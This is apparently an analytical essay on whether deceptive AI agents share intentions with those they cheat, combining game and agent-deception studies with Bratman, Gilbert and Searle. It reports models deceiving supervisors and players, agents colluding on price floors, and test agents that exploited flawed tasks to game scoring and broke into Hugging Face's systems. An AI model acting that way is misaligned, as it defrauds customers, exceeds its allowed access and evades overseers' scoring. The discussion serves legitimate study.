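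Gemini never mentioned an alliance bank in the 16 games against copies of itself. It talked instead about taking turns, using the word "rotation" 377 times, compared with 12 times against other models. The author infers that Gemini cooperates when it expects cooperation in return and exploits players it considers weak. The copies may instead have responded differently to its first offers, leading the conversation elsewhere. The author also points out that each copy won about a quarter of the games, but this isn't evidence of fairness, because four equally skilled players would each win about a quarter even if they all cheated one another.

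### Why people beat the AI players

The author then put the game online, where each human faced three AI players. People won 88.4% of 605 completed games, while Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7% of its games against them. The author concludes that AI deception works on other AIs but not yet on people.

The results don't really test this claim, because few people faced the scheme. The phrase "alliance bank" came up only seven times in about 600 games. The author attributes the human victories to the AI players fighting each other. When an AI player captured a pile, it targeted another AI player 86% of the time, compared with the 67% expected by chance, since two of its three opponents were AIs. Whether or not people saw through any lies, they could wait while the AI players weakened one another.

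Only about one in ten people who opened the game finished it. The human had already been eliminated in 0.7% of the abandoned games, so elimination was rarely the reason people quit. But some may have quit because they could see they were losing.

The author also counted 1,245 "gaslighting phrases" by AI players in the games against people, and exactly 1,000 of these were "as promised". According to the author, the models used them around the time they broke promises. But a player that has just kept a promise could say the same thing, so the count alone doesn't show whether a promise was broken.

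### Deception over a long job

Outside games, an agent may build trust over weeks of ordinary work. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a job with 11 models. A "performer" agent did 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, such as studying competitors and planning a product launch. A supervisor agent reviewed each attempt and updated its trust in the performer on a scale from −1 to 1, starting at 0. The researchers sometimes introduced a problem, such as missing survey data or an impatient investor. Afterwards, another model read the whole history and marked the rounds it considered deceptive.

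| Model | Rounds marked as deceptive | Supervisor's average trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 21% | 0.09 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 25% | 0.46 |
| **o3** | 41% | 0.30 |
| **GPT-OSS 120B** | 76% | −0.18 |
| **DeepSeek V3 (March 2025)** | 79% | −0.90 |

Across all 11 models, those that deceived more were generally trusted less. An agent saving its betrayal for later would first have to win trust, and the most deceptive models never did. In one exception, the supervisor trusted o3 more than Claude Sonnet 4, although o3 deceived it about twice as often. These averages cover the whole job, so they can't show whether o3 earned that trust before it began to deceive.

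Xu and colleagues describe a "chain of deception" that looks more like preparation. In round three, a Qwen3 model cited documents from earlier rounds without saying where they came from, and the supervisor praised its work. In round four, the start-up's board demanded proof that the product was ready for large companies, and the model gave a figure of 33% that didn't appear in the file it cited. The supervisor's approval may have made this easier, but nothing suggests that the model did its earlier work for that purpose.

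The effect of pressure also points to opportunism, because an agent's deception would depend less on problems that arose by chance if it were following a long-term plan. DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate rose from 21% when the problems put little pressure on it to 48% when the pressure was critical. GPT-4o's rate rose from 46% to 65% and then fell to 51% at the critical level.

Some of what the study counts as deception may be error. The auditing model was supposed to mark a statement as deceptive only if an intent to mislead was plausible. But Xu and colleagues reason that the problems gave the performer a motive to lie, so they treat any related departure from the facts as strategic rather than as a hallucination (an unintentional invention). A careless model would therefore look deceptive. Three human experts largely agreed with the auditor on 155 rounds, but they could judge only what the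 performer wrote, not its intent.

Not all of the deception was spontaneous, either. In one of the study's sample problems, the chief executive tells the consultants to exaggerate what they can deliver, so a performer that exaggerates is following an order.

### A defector with a script

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) wanted to study agents that seem cooperative at first, build credibility and gradually defect. Four agents shared a resource, such as a lake full of fish, for up to 12 rounds. The researchers instructed one of them to undermine the others rather than waiting for such behaviour to arise. Before each game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans for what this agent would say and take in every round. Claude discarded unsuitable plans and scored the rest on expected gain, persuasiveness, difficulty of detection and fit with the intended behaviour.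 The agent followed the best plan, which Claude adjusted after each round.

The table shows the average number of rounds the resource lasted. The last column combines six kinds of uncooperative behaviour, including open greed and false promises.

| Model playing all four agents | No scripted defector | One scripted defector |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini** | 12 | 6.0 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 12 | 5.2 |
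| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 10 | 3.5 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 8 | 2.0 |
| **Mistral Large** | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 1 | 1.0 |

A single defector did serious damage among agents that could otherwise manage the resource. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average catch per agent fell from 120 units to 48. Without a defector, only the two GPT models sustained the resource for all 12 rounds in every game. The Mistral 7B agents used it up in one round even when all four were supposed to cooperate.

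Openly greedy agents destroyed the resource fastest, while those that made false promises let it last longer. A deceiver has to appear somewhat cooperative, which slows the damage. Since the defector was scripted, the study can't show whether a model would choose such a strategy.

A record of moves can be misleading. In one sample plan, which Claude wrote before the game began, the agent would take six to eight units a round for six rounds while warning that it would punish anyone who took more than eight. In round seven it would seize 40 units. The plan's stated reason was that "agent4" had taken 15, though agent4 hadn't yet taken anything when Claude wrote it. In the record, the agent's moves would look like cooperation followed by retaliation.

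## Can a deceiver and its victim share an intention?

On the leading philosophical account, a deceiver and its victim can share an intention during their early, honest deals. Philosophers disagree about whether the two can also share one in the deal where the deceiver cheats, and therefore about what the deceiver does wrong.

Three versions of the printer-parts case bring out the differences:

1. In the later fraud, the seller and the buyer complete twenty small orders. The seller fills every one, but intends all along to cheat on a bulk order afterwards. Do the two share an intention to carry out the twenty orders?
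2. In the hidden fraud, they agree on the bulk order, and the seller already intends to keep the $5,000 and ship nothing. Do they share an intention to carry out the bulk order?
3. The undecided seller accepts the bulk order and the money, and will decide later whether to ship. Do they share an intention to carry out the bulk order in this case?

### Bratman's conditions

Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, compares two people walking together down Fifth Avenue with a stranger who happens to be beside them. All three keep a similar pace and avoid bumping into each other. Each knows what the others are doing and does what suits him best in response, so their actions are in game-theoretic equilibrium, but only two of them are walking together. The stranger may even want to hold the others up, and walk peacefully beside them only because he can't find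 a way to do it. A selfish player who cooperates until the last round of a repeated game is in much the same position as the stranger.

The difference, according to Bratman, is that the two companions share an intention. He explains this in terms of the intentions that people have on their own. Someone who intends to do something, and doesn't just want or expect it, is under rational pressure to find the means, rule out options that would prevent it, and not keep reopening the question. Two people share an intention to do something together if they meet these conditions:

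1. Each intends that they do it.
2. Each intends that they do it by way of the other's intention as well as their own, and by way of subplans that mesh. Subplans mesh when it is possible to carry out all of them together.
3. Each keeps this intention as long as the other does, and only that long.
4. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Bratman adds that partners will normally be willing to help each other if the help isn't too burdensome, and will adjust to each other's actions in ways that keep the joint activity on course.

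Two of his examples show what the second condition excludes. In one, two people each plan to make the other go for a walk by twisting his arm. Each intends that they walk, but neither intends that the other walk by his own decision. In the other, a man intends that he and a friend travel to New York. He wants the friend to go willingly, but the friend means to drive, and the man plans to trick him into taking the train. He relies on the friend's intention to go to New York while overriding the friend's plan for getting there.

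Fraud resembles the train example. A fraudulent seller, unlike a robber, needs the buyer to decide to pay. The seller must therefore rely on the buyer's intention, and only the requirement of meshing subplans prevents the two from sharing an intention.

*Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, a set of course notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, calls this the best developed theory of shared intention. According to the notes, Bratman offered his conditions in 1992 as both necessary and sufficient, but since 1997 he has claimed only that they are sufficient. If a seller and a buyer fail one of them, the theory gives no reason to say that they share an intention, but they might still share one in some other way.

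### Which condition fails

A seller who plans to defraud the buyer later still meets all the conditions for sharing an intention during the first twenty sales. The seller intends that these sales go through, and that they do so through the buyer's own choice to order. It adjusts its delivery dates to the buyer's needs, and if a parcel goes missing, it sends another because it needs a satisfied customer. Its intention to complete these orders lasts as long as the buyer's does. Both sides know all this. The buyer doesn't know why the seller is helpful, but the conditions don't require that knowledge.

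This verdict depends on treating the twenty orders as a complete activity. Suppose the buyer thinks of them as the start of a lasting supply arrangement, which the seller doesn't intend. They then share an intention to carry out each small order, but they don't share the larger plan that the buyer believes they have.

In the hidden fraud, the seller fails the first condition, because a sale is an exchange of money for goods and the seller doesn't intend that exchange to take place. If the activity is described only as the buyer placing an order and paying for it, both of them do intend it. But the buyer's plan for the order includes receiving the parts and the seller's plan excludes it, so their subplans don't mesh, and the seller doesn't intend them to. The buyer is worse off than the friend on the train, who does get to New York.

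An honest seller can also fail to deliver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out that Bratman requires partners to intend that their subplans mesh, and that two people can share an intention even if they fail completely to make their plans fit. A seller whose supplier goes bankrupt may therefore have shared an intention with the buyer, even though the buyer ends up without the goods, just as if the seller had deceived them.

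A hidden part of the deceiver's plan is harder to classify if it conflicts with none of the victim's plans. Suppose the seller delivers the parts, installs them at the repair firm, and secretly copies the firm's customer records while there. The firm has never considered this possibility. The seller can both install the parts and copy the records, so the subplans mesh by the definition. The firm would object if it knew, but that hypothetical objection isn't part of any of its plans.

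The best reply is that the seller must intend that the two plans mesh, not merely benefit when they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains that partners lack the right attitude if their plans fit by accident and they wouldn't adjust them if a conflict arose. So if the seller would pick the lock were the firm to lock its records away, the seller doesn't intend that the plans mesh. The drawback is that this test depends on what the seller would do in a situation that may never come up.

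The undecided seller also seems to fail the first condition, because it hasn't decided whether to ship and so does not yet intend to. Plans are usually incomplete, but someone can intend to do a thing without having settled every detail. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Bratman gives the example of someone who intends to visit his sister in Boston but hasn't worked out how to get from the airport to her house. A seller that has decided to ship but hasn't chosen a courier is in the same position.

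Some sellers that say they will decide later do intend to deliver, but will drop that intention if a better chance comes along. That alone doesn't make them dishonest, since an honest seller would also drop its plan to deliver if its warehouse burned down. Honest and dishonest sellers differ in what would make them reconsider. The third condition requires the seller's intention to last as long as the buyer's. The buyer's payment shows how firmly the buyer intends the deal, but it is also what leads the dishonest seller to reconsider.

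The agent in Gatta and colleagues' model is an extreme case, because it weighs honest service against betrayal at every moment. Bratman thinks intentions should resist such constant reconsideration. An agent that never settles the question may only be predicting that honest service will remain worthwhile. Its relationship with its customers would then be like the one between the stranger on Fifth Avenue and the people beside him.

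### What the victim intends

The buyer in the hidden fraud still intends that the two of them complete the bulk order. It may seem odd that the buyer can intend this, because it can't decide what the seller does. The philosopher David Velleman raised this problem for shared intention in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a person can intend only what he thinks is his to settle, but what happens in a shared activity also depends on what the other person decides.

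Bratman answers that each partner can be confident that the other will carry on if he does, and that this gives each enough control to intend the whole activity. The buyer has this confidence, so it can intend that they act together. But its confidence is misplaced, and Bratman's third condition requires the two intentions to actually depend on each other, so the buyer's intention that they act together is not shared.

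Common knowledge also fails, but only because another condition has failed first. The buyer can't know that the seller intends to deliver if the seller doesn't. Some philosophers doubt that common knowledge is needed. *Cooperation*, by Salomone-Sehr, describes Kirk Ludwig's example of operators at separate sites who must all act to launch a missile after an attack on their country. They can't communicate, and each has reason to doubt that the others are alive. If they all follow the procedure, they act in a coordinated way, although none of them knows that the others are taking part.

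Whether the seller and buyer share an intention shouldn't depend on common knowledge alone. An honest seller whose confirmation message got lost would also lack common knowledge with its buyer, even though it deceived no one.

### Acting together without cooperating

Two parties may share an intention without cooperating. In a 1992 paper, Bratman described a kind of joint activity that he called "shared cooperative activity". Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features as responsiveness to each other, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to supporting each other. In his 2014 book *Shared Agency*, Bratman treats shared cooperative activity as a subset of shared intentional activity, which is what people do because they share an intention.

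Salomone-Sehr cites an example from that book, in which Japanese troops force British prisoners of war to help build a bridge over the River Kwai. The troops and the prisoners may share an intention to build the bridge, but they aren't cooperating, because the troops are coercing the prisoners. Bratman adopts this use of "cooperative" only tentatively. Blomberg starts from a weaker requirement, that people who share a cooperative intention can't rationally and intentionally use physical force on each other to get it carried out in a certain way. The bridge-building probably wouldn't meet even this requirement, though a fraudulent seller would.

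Deception can have the same effect as coercion. In his 2022 lecture, Bratman asks whether partners have obligations to each other if one of them joined because of "significant deception" by the other. He describes the two as sharing an intention, so he doesn't think deception always prevents a shared intention. Yet someone who tricks a friend onto the train doesn't share an intention with that friend. These examples are consistent if it matters what the deception is about. A person who is wrong about why a partner is taking part can still share an intention with that partner, but if the person is wrong about what the two of them are going to do, their plans may not mesh.

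The same distinction separates the hidden fraud from the later one. During the twenty orders, the buyer is wrong about the seller's reasons but right about what will happen to each order. When the buyer places the bulk order, it is wrong about what will happen to that order.

Salomone-Sehr separates cooperation from shared intention more sharply than Bratman does. In his view, people cooperate if their actions fit together to serve a common purpose and none of them undermines, or tries to undermine, another's agency as part of the activity. Coercion undermines agency by bypassing it, and exploitation does so by "hijacking" it.

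One of his examples involves two footballers, Azealia and Bryn, who can score only if they coordinate. Bryn sets out to take most of the credit. Azealia knows they will miss if both compete for it, so she lets Bryn outshine her, and she makes this part of her plan because otherwise her competitive streak would take over. Both players now intend to score by way of Bryn outshining Azealia. They share this intention, but Salomone-Sehr argues that Bryn is taking advantage of Azealia and that they aren't cooperating under that description.

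His definition rules out cooperation in the hidden fraud but is less clear about the twenty small orders. The seller cheats on none of them, and the definition concerns only what someone does as part of the activity, so they may count as cooperation. But the seller uses the buyer's good experience of each order to exploit the buyer later, and an attempt to undermine someone's agency is enough to prevent cooperation. The case against cooperation is stronger if the seller fills the orders at a loss than if it fills them mainly for the $10 margin.

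Salomone-Sehr also argues that people can cooperate without sharing an intention. At a climbing gym, Dominique wants to practise teaching and starts telling Claude which holds to grab. Claude would rather be alone, but he follows her instructions to avoid upsetting her. He doesn't intend for them to have a lesson, yet their actions fit together and neither undermines the other. Similarly, an undecided seller that ends up delivering might have cooperated with the buyer on the bulk order without the two ever sharing an intention to complete it.

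These uses of the word differ from the one in game theory, where the seller cooperates in all twenty small orders simply by delivering. A game theorist can therefore say that an agent cooperates first and exploits later without implying that it ever shared an intention or respected its partner's agency. Salomone-Sehr argues that mutual benefit is not enough for cooperation. Exploited workers may be better off than unemployed ones, he says, but this doesn't mean they are cooperating with the firm that exploits them.

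### Whether the seller's motive matters

The twenty small orders meet Bratman's conditions partly because he leaves motives out of them. In a lecture, Bratman (2014) describes two people who paint a house together, one because he can't stand the colour and the other because of the mildew. Participants' reasons can even be incompatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of legislators from rival parties who pass a law together, each for reasons the other finds unacceptable.

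Other philosophers require partners to have more in common. Christine Korsgaard holds that people who interact must treat each other's reasons as reasons for themselves too, and Raimo Tuomela requires reasons that the whole group shares. These requirements seem too strict, since they would exclude the legislators as well as the fraudulent seller, and people often manage to do things together because they don't have to agree on why.

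The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a less demanding limit. Partners may have different or incompatible reasons, but the activity may no longer count as shared if one person's motive is too manipulative, such as doing something with another person to gain more control over them. The seller in the later fraud comes close to this, because it fills small orders to get the buyer to trust it with a large sum.

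According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, there may be an exception if the partner understands the motive and is still willing to take part. The supplier that openly warns a repair firm that it will raise prices later would fall under this exception. The rival legislators don't need the exception, but they too usually know each other's aims.

People can act together even when one of them hides a harmless motive. An apprentice may hide his plan to open his own shop one day, and he and his employer can still make a table together. The seller's motive is worse because its plan depends on the buyer's mistake and uses the buyer's participation against the buyer. The employer might be annoyed to discover the apprentice's plan but would still want the table, while a buyer that discovered the seller's plan would have no reason to keep building up the seller's record.

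Even so, the seller and buyer seem to share an intention during the twenty orders, although the seller's purpose makes the activity less than cooperative. Bratman identifies a shared intention by its role in coordinating people's actions and plans and giving them a framework for bargaining. The seller and buyer agree prices, arrange deliveries and sort out missing parcels. If they share no intention, something else has to explain how they manage this so well.

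The alternative also needs a threshold, because sellers often have mixed motives and the encyclopedia gives no rule for how manipulative a motive has to be. A seller that wants its margin and also hopes to exploit the buyer some day would be hard to classify. With Bratman's distinction, we can say that all such sellers share an intention with the buyer and argue separately about how cooperative each one is.

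### Gilbert and insincere agreement

Margaret Gilbert, in *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009), holds that a shared intention consists of a joint commitment to intend something "as a body", and that people can't share an intention without one. An agreement is enough to create this commitment. If Gina asks Harry whether they should go to the library that afternoon and Harry says "Sure", Gina can tell a friend that they intend to go.

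According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a commitment comes into force when everyone openly expresses readiness for it, and it ends only when everyone agrees to end it. While it lasts, each party owes it to the others to do its part. In Gilbert's best-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together, and Jack goes too fast for Sue to keep up. Sue has a right to rebuke him that a passer-by doesn't have, and only she can release him from his part.

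Gilbert's account doesn't require each party to have a matching intention of its own. As Salomone-Sehr explains, Gilbert holds that two people can share an intention to take a walk even if neither personally intends to take it. So there may have been a shared intention even though the fraudulent seller never intended to ship.

It is difficult to say whether two people share an intention when one of them expresses readiness insincerely. Suppose Harry says "Sure" but has already decided to spend the afternoon elsewhere. If expressing readiness is enough, he and Gina share an intention to go to the library, and he breaks it by staying away. If he must actually be ready, they share no intention, and Gina is mistaken when she tells her friend about their plans.

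The first answer fits the way people talk. Gina would naturally complain that they were going to the library and Harry didn't turn up. If she learned that he never meant to come, she wouldn't withdraw that complaint, and she would probably also complain that he deceived her. The first answer also fits Gilbert's claim that an appropriate agreement is enough for a shared intention, since an insincere agreement still seems to be an agreement, just as an insincere promise is still a promise. Under the other answer, a dishonest seller could rebut the buyer's complaint by proving that it had been lying from the start.

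Gilbert's view of coercion gives some further support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks people have obligations to their partners even when those partners forced them to join. If a threat doesn't cancel a victim's commitment, it would be strange for a lie to cancel the liar's own commitment. But a person who gives in to a threat may really be ready to take part, given the alternative, while the liar isn't ready at all. The encyclopedia also mentions a more general worry that people can all express readiness to do something together without committing themselves to it.

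If insincere words are enough to create a joint commitment, the seller in the hidden fraud wrongs the buyer both by deceiving it and by failing to do what it owes the buyer under that commitment. If both parties must really be ready to commit, there is no joint commitment to violate, and the seller's only wrongs are the deception and the harm that follows from it.

Under the first answer, the undecided seller is mistaken in thinking that it can choose later whether to deliver. Once it has agreed, only the seller and the buyer together can call off the order. The seller does its part if it eventually ships, but if it keeps the money without shipping, it breaks the commitment in the same way as a seller that had planned to do so from the start.

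In the later fraud, the seller meets all its commitments under the first twenty orders and wrongs the buyer only in the bulk order, which is a new agreement. Some later exploitation breaks no joint commitment. For example, if the seller keeps a password from the last small order and uses it months later to steal customer records, the buyer can accuse it of theft but not of failing to do its part in the orders.

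Bratman would explain the wrong through ordinary morality. He agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but thinks these come from promises, assurances and the reliance that people deliberately create. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links his view to the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's principle that people should live up to expectations they intentionally created in others. The fraudulent seller violates this principle whether or not it shared an intention with the buyer.

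Gilbert and Bratman also disagree about a deceiver whose victim is an accomplice. Suppose two sellers plan a fraud together and one runs off with all the money. Bratman considers a similar case, in which a pillager and a plunderer raid a village and the plunderer doesn't search hard enough for loot. Bratman says the pillager has no right to complain, because nobody can have an obligation to do his part in something so wrong. Gilbert replies that the plunderer does owe the pillager his part, but says this obligation is of a special, non-moral kind. Her view would give the cheated seller a complaint against its partner that Bratman's view rules out.

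Many philosophers find Gilbert's rule against withdrawing alone too strong. Bratman imagines two admirers of Ayn Rand who sing together after each has said "no obligations". They seem to share an intention to sing, although either may stop at any time. A seller could likewise tell the buyer that it might keep the money, but then it wouldn't be deceiving the buyer, who presumably wouldn't pay.

Another problem with saying that insincere words are enough is that the hidden fraudster would share an intention to deliver even though it has no plan to deliver and takes no steps towards doing so. We could use this shared intention to work out what the fraudster owes the buyer, but not to predict what it will do. Bratman's account, by contrast, explains how partners coordinate, but it needs separate moral principles to explain why the buyer has been wronged.

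### Searle and one-sided we-intentions

John Searle holds that people who act together each have in their own mind a "we-intention", an intention of the form "we are doing this", which can't be broken down into ordinary individual intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, a person can have a we-intention even if nobody else does. Someone who sees a man leaning against a stalled car may start to push and think "we are pushing the car", while the man is only stretching his calves before a run. The helper would have the same we-intention even if he were hallucinating the man.

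The buyer in the hidden fraud resembles this helper. It thinks "we are carrying out this order", and its we-intention is the same as it would be with an honest seller. The seller has no such intention and only acts as though it did. The undecided seller also lacks the intention, at least until it decides.

Searle's account describes the victim's mistake well, but it doesn't fully explain what sharing an intention involves. Two people can both have we-intentions without sharing an intention, for example if one thinks they are going to the beach and the other thinks they are spending the day in the library. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle doesn't say how the intentions of different people must be related. Elisabeth Pacherie argues that his treatment of people who only imagine they have a partner contradicts his own view of the mind, though the encyclopedia suggests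 her criticism may be uncharitable.

It is also unclear how Searle's account applies to the later fraud. He imagines business graduates who have read Adam Smith and believe that they will each help humanity by pursuing their own interests. Each intends to do his part in this way, but Searle thinks that they aren't acting collectively, because they lack the cooperative attitude that a we-intention requires. A seller that fills small orders purely for later gain may be like these graduates, but so may an honest seller that cares only about its margin.

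If so, the seller in many ordinary sales has no we-intention, and an honest buyer may not have one either. Searle's account would then separate traders by whether they think of a sale as something they do together, not by whether the seller is honest.

The table shows what the three accounts imply, with Gilbert's divided according to whether insincere words are enough.

| Account | Twenty orders before a later fraud | Bulk order with a hidden fraud | Bulk order with an undecided seller |
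|---|---|---|---|
| **Bratman** | Shared, but perhaps not cooperative | Conditions fail, because the seller doesn't intend the exchange or meshing subplans | Conditions fail, because the seller hasn't formed the intention |
| **Gilbert, if insincere words are enough** | Shared, and the seller does its part | Shared, and the seller breaks the joint commitment | Shared, and the seller can't cancel it alone |
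| **Gilbert, if readiness must be real** | Shared, and the seller does its part | Not shared, and the wrong is the deception | Not shared if the seller isn't ready to be bound |
| **Searle** | Each side may or may not have a we-intention | At most the buyer has a we-intention | At most the buyer has one until the seller decides |

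## When AI agents act together, do they share a plan or only coordinate?

The philosophical accounts of shared intention depend on what each party intends, which outsiders can rarely check. With an AI agent, researchers can rerun a situation, change one fact and see whether the agent still does the same thing. They can therefore test whether two agents that cheat a buyer share a plan or only have separate goals that fit together for a time.

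### What one agent intends

Ward and colleagues say that an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The loss of the car is only a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

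The same reasoning applies to two sellers who defraud the printer-parts buyer. Seller A spends $20 to vouch for seller B. The buyer then prepays B $5,000, and B ships nothing, keeps $4,000 and gives A $1,000. If A stays silent, the buyer orders from an honest rival and A gets nothing, so vouching is worth $980 to A. The table shows what A would earn by staying silent if one outcome were fixed in advance.

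| Outcome fixed in advance | A's profit from staying silent | Does A intend this outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| **The buyer prepays B** | $1,000 | Yes, because silence is now at least as good as vouching |
| **The honest rival loses the order** | $0 | No |
| **B ends up with $4,000** | $0 | No |

Seller A intends the prepayment but not seller B's profit. B also intends the prepayment, so the two sellers have a common goal, but each may see the other only as a means to it. The definition covers one agent making one decision, so it doesn't settle whether they share a plan.

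Experimenters often don't know an agent's payoffs, so Ward and colleagues also define intention using only behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. In one experiment, a user told GPT-4 about a suspected heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this definition, it had intended to get the user an ambulance.

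The test can go wrong when the added fact changes more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user said they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably drew GPT-4's attention to what the text was about, but under the test, the refusal would mean that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

### Joint goals and shared plans

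Around 1990, computer scientists began to define teamwork precisely enough to program it. In *Teamwork* (1991), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque compare ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following the rules of the road, but only the drivers in the convoy are travelling together. According to Cohen and Levesque, a team like this has a joint persistent goal, which requires three things:

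1. All members believe that they haven't yet achieved the goal.
2. All of them want to achieve it.
3. Each keeps pursuing it until they all believe that they have achieved it, that they can't, or that there is no longer any point. A member who discovers one of these things alone may stop pursuing the goal, but must then try to let the others know.

The members must also believe all this about each other. So a convoy driver who decides the trip is pointless can't just turn off at the next exit, as a driver in ordinary traffic could.

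In a military simulation that Milind Tambe described in 1997, a company of helicopters sent a scout ahead and waited for its report. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely. Tambe then built teams that had explicit joint goals and could reassign a lost member's role.

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans (1996) focuses more on how partners divide the work. It distinguishes intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. Members of a group with a SharedPlan intend that the group succeed, and they agree on a "recipe", a set of steps for doing so. For each step, some member or subgroup has a plan to carry it out, and the others intend that they succeed. The recipe may be incomplete at first, and nobody needs to know how every step will be done. A member who intends that a partner's step succeed has reason to help with it and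 to avoid plans that would interfere with it.

### Three tests, and who can pass them

These theories suggest three ways to test whether sellers A and B share a plan. The first is to make B fail, for example by freezing its bank account before the buyer pays, and see whether A helps. The second is to make the original scheme impossible and see whether they work out another one together. The third is to tell only A that the buyer has discovered the fraud. If they have a joint persistent goal, A should tell B instead of quietly leaving.

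An agent with only its own goal can also pass these tests if helping its partner is the easiest way to reach that goal. A wants its $1,000, so it may lend B an account or suggest a new scheme. The tests are more informative if the experimenter first secures A's goal, as in Ward and colleagues' definition. Suppose A has already received $1,000 that it will keep whatever happens, and B's account is then frozen. If A still helps, it probably wants more than its own share, although it might be hoping for future business with B or might help anyone who asks.

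An agent that plans to cheat later can pass all three tests in their ordinary form. During the twenty small orders, the fraudulent seller has good reason to help the buyer, adjust plans and report problems. But it can't report that it doesn't intend to supply the buyer honestly in the long run. If the buyer believes they share that long-term goal, the seller fails the reporting test from the start. The buyer can't detect this from the seller's silence, because an honest seller with nothing to report would also be silent.

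Guaranteeing the seller's gain in advance could expose its motive. A seller that behaves well only to get the $5,000 prepayment has no reason to replace a lost parcel once it believes the money will arrive regardless. An honest seller that cares only about its margin might also stop replacing parcels, so stopping shows a selfish motive but not necessarily a planned fraud. A seller that suspects a test can
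 keep behaving well.

### Inferring a joint plan from moves

Researchers have also built models that infer joint intentions from agents' actions. Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues introduced one in *Coordinate to Cooperate or Compete* (2016) and compared it with people playing simple games on a grid. The model includes two kinds of player. A cooperative player imagines a single mind controlling both players for their combined benefit, then carries out its own half of that plan. A competitive player predicts what the other will do and picks the best reply for itself. The model then calculates which kind of player would be more likely to make the observed moves.

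Suppose two players meet in a narrow corridor and one steps aside, losing a turn. If a cooperative player would do this 80% of the time and a competitive one 10% of the time, an observer who initially thought the two types equally likely should now be 89% sure that the player is cooperative. After a second such move, the observer should be 98% sure.

Later models handle larger groups. Michael Shum and colleagues (2019) used one to infer which of several players were on the same team. In *Too Many Cooks* (Sarah Wu and colleagues, 2021), simulated cooks infer which task each of the others is working on, so they can join in or do something else.

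A deceiver that needs its partner's trust would also step aside 80% of the time. The observer would become more confident that it was facing a cooperative player. That would accurately describe how the deceiver chooses its moves during the preparatory stage, so the observer's only mistake would be about how long the cooperation will last.

### Price floors with and without messages

Cartels are a simple case of several agents exploiting a third party, their customers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which three to eight agents, each seeking to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost each of them the same. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still colluded, matching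 each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

Each agent can have a selfish reason to keep its price up. Suppose the wholesale price of 10 that one agent mentioned is in dollars, and four sellers each charge $14 and share 100 customers equally. Each makes a profit of $100. A seller that cuts its price to $13.99 could take every customer and make $399. But if the others match the cut before anyone buys, it makes only $99.75. So a seller that expects its rivals to match a cut can do best by staying at $14, even if the sellers have no agreement.

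Ward and colleagues' test can't distinguish a seller that joined a shared plan from one that only watches the listings. A selfish seller would undercut its rivals if they were certain to stay at $14 whatever happened, so in both cases a seller that kept its price high must have done so partly to keep theirs high.

Sellers' responses to a mistake would better show whether they share a plan. If one seller accidentally listed its goods at $11, partners in a shared plan would have reason to point out the error and wait for a correction, whereas sellers that only match prices would lower theirs too. Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

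The messages provide some evidence of a shared plan. In the first round, one agent told the others that a price war would hurt everyone and that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". Dividing the market this way would give each seller a different role, much like the steps of a SharedPlan. An agent could still agree to a price floor while intending to undercut it. Without messages, separate goals and price-matching are enough to explain the result.

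### The Hugging Face incident

The agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 cooperated much more closely. OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Most of those that joined the attack hoped to find out how the scoring worked.

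They didn't win Hugging Face's trust first, so the attack had no preparatory stage. But their dealings with each other provide evidence on all three tests:

- **Helping:** Agents often shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail.
- **Replanning:** One agent was responsible for a shared file, which disappeared while that agent wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the responsible agent could replace it. It announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The first agent later returned and thanked it.
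- **Reporting:** When an agent lost its access to Hugging Face, it told the others that this line of work was dead. An earlier agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more time left.

The agents also held each other to their promises. One had agreed to a risky experiment but tried to put it off for two hours, and another urged it to "please honor commit". Gilbert argues that people in a joint commitment have the standing to make such demands of each other. The reluctant agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead, but METR couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

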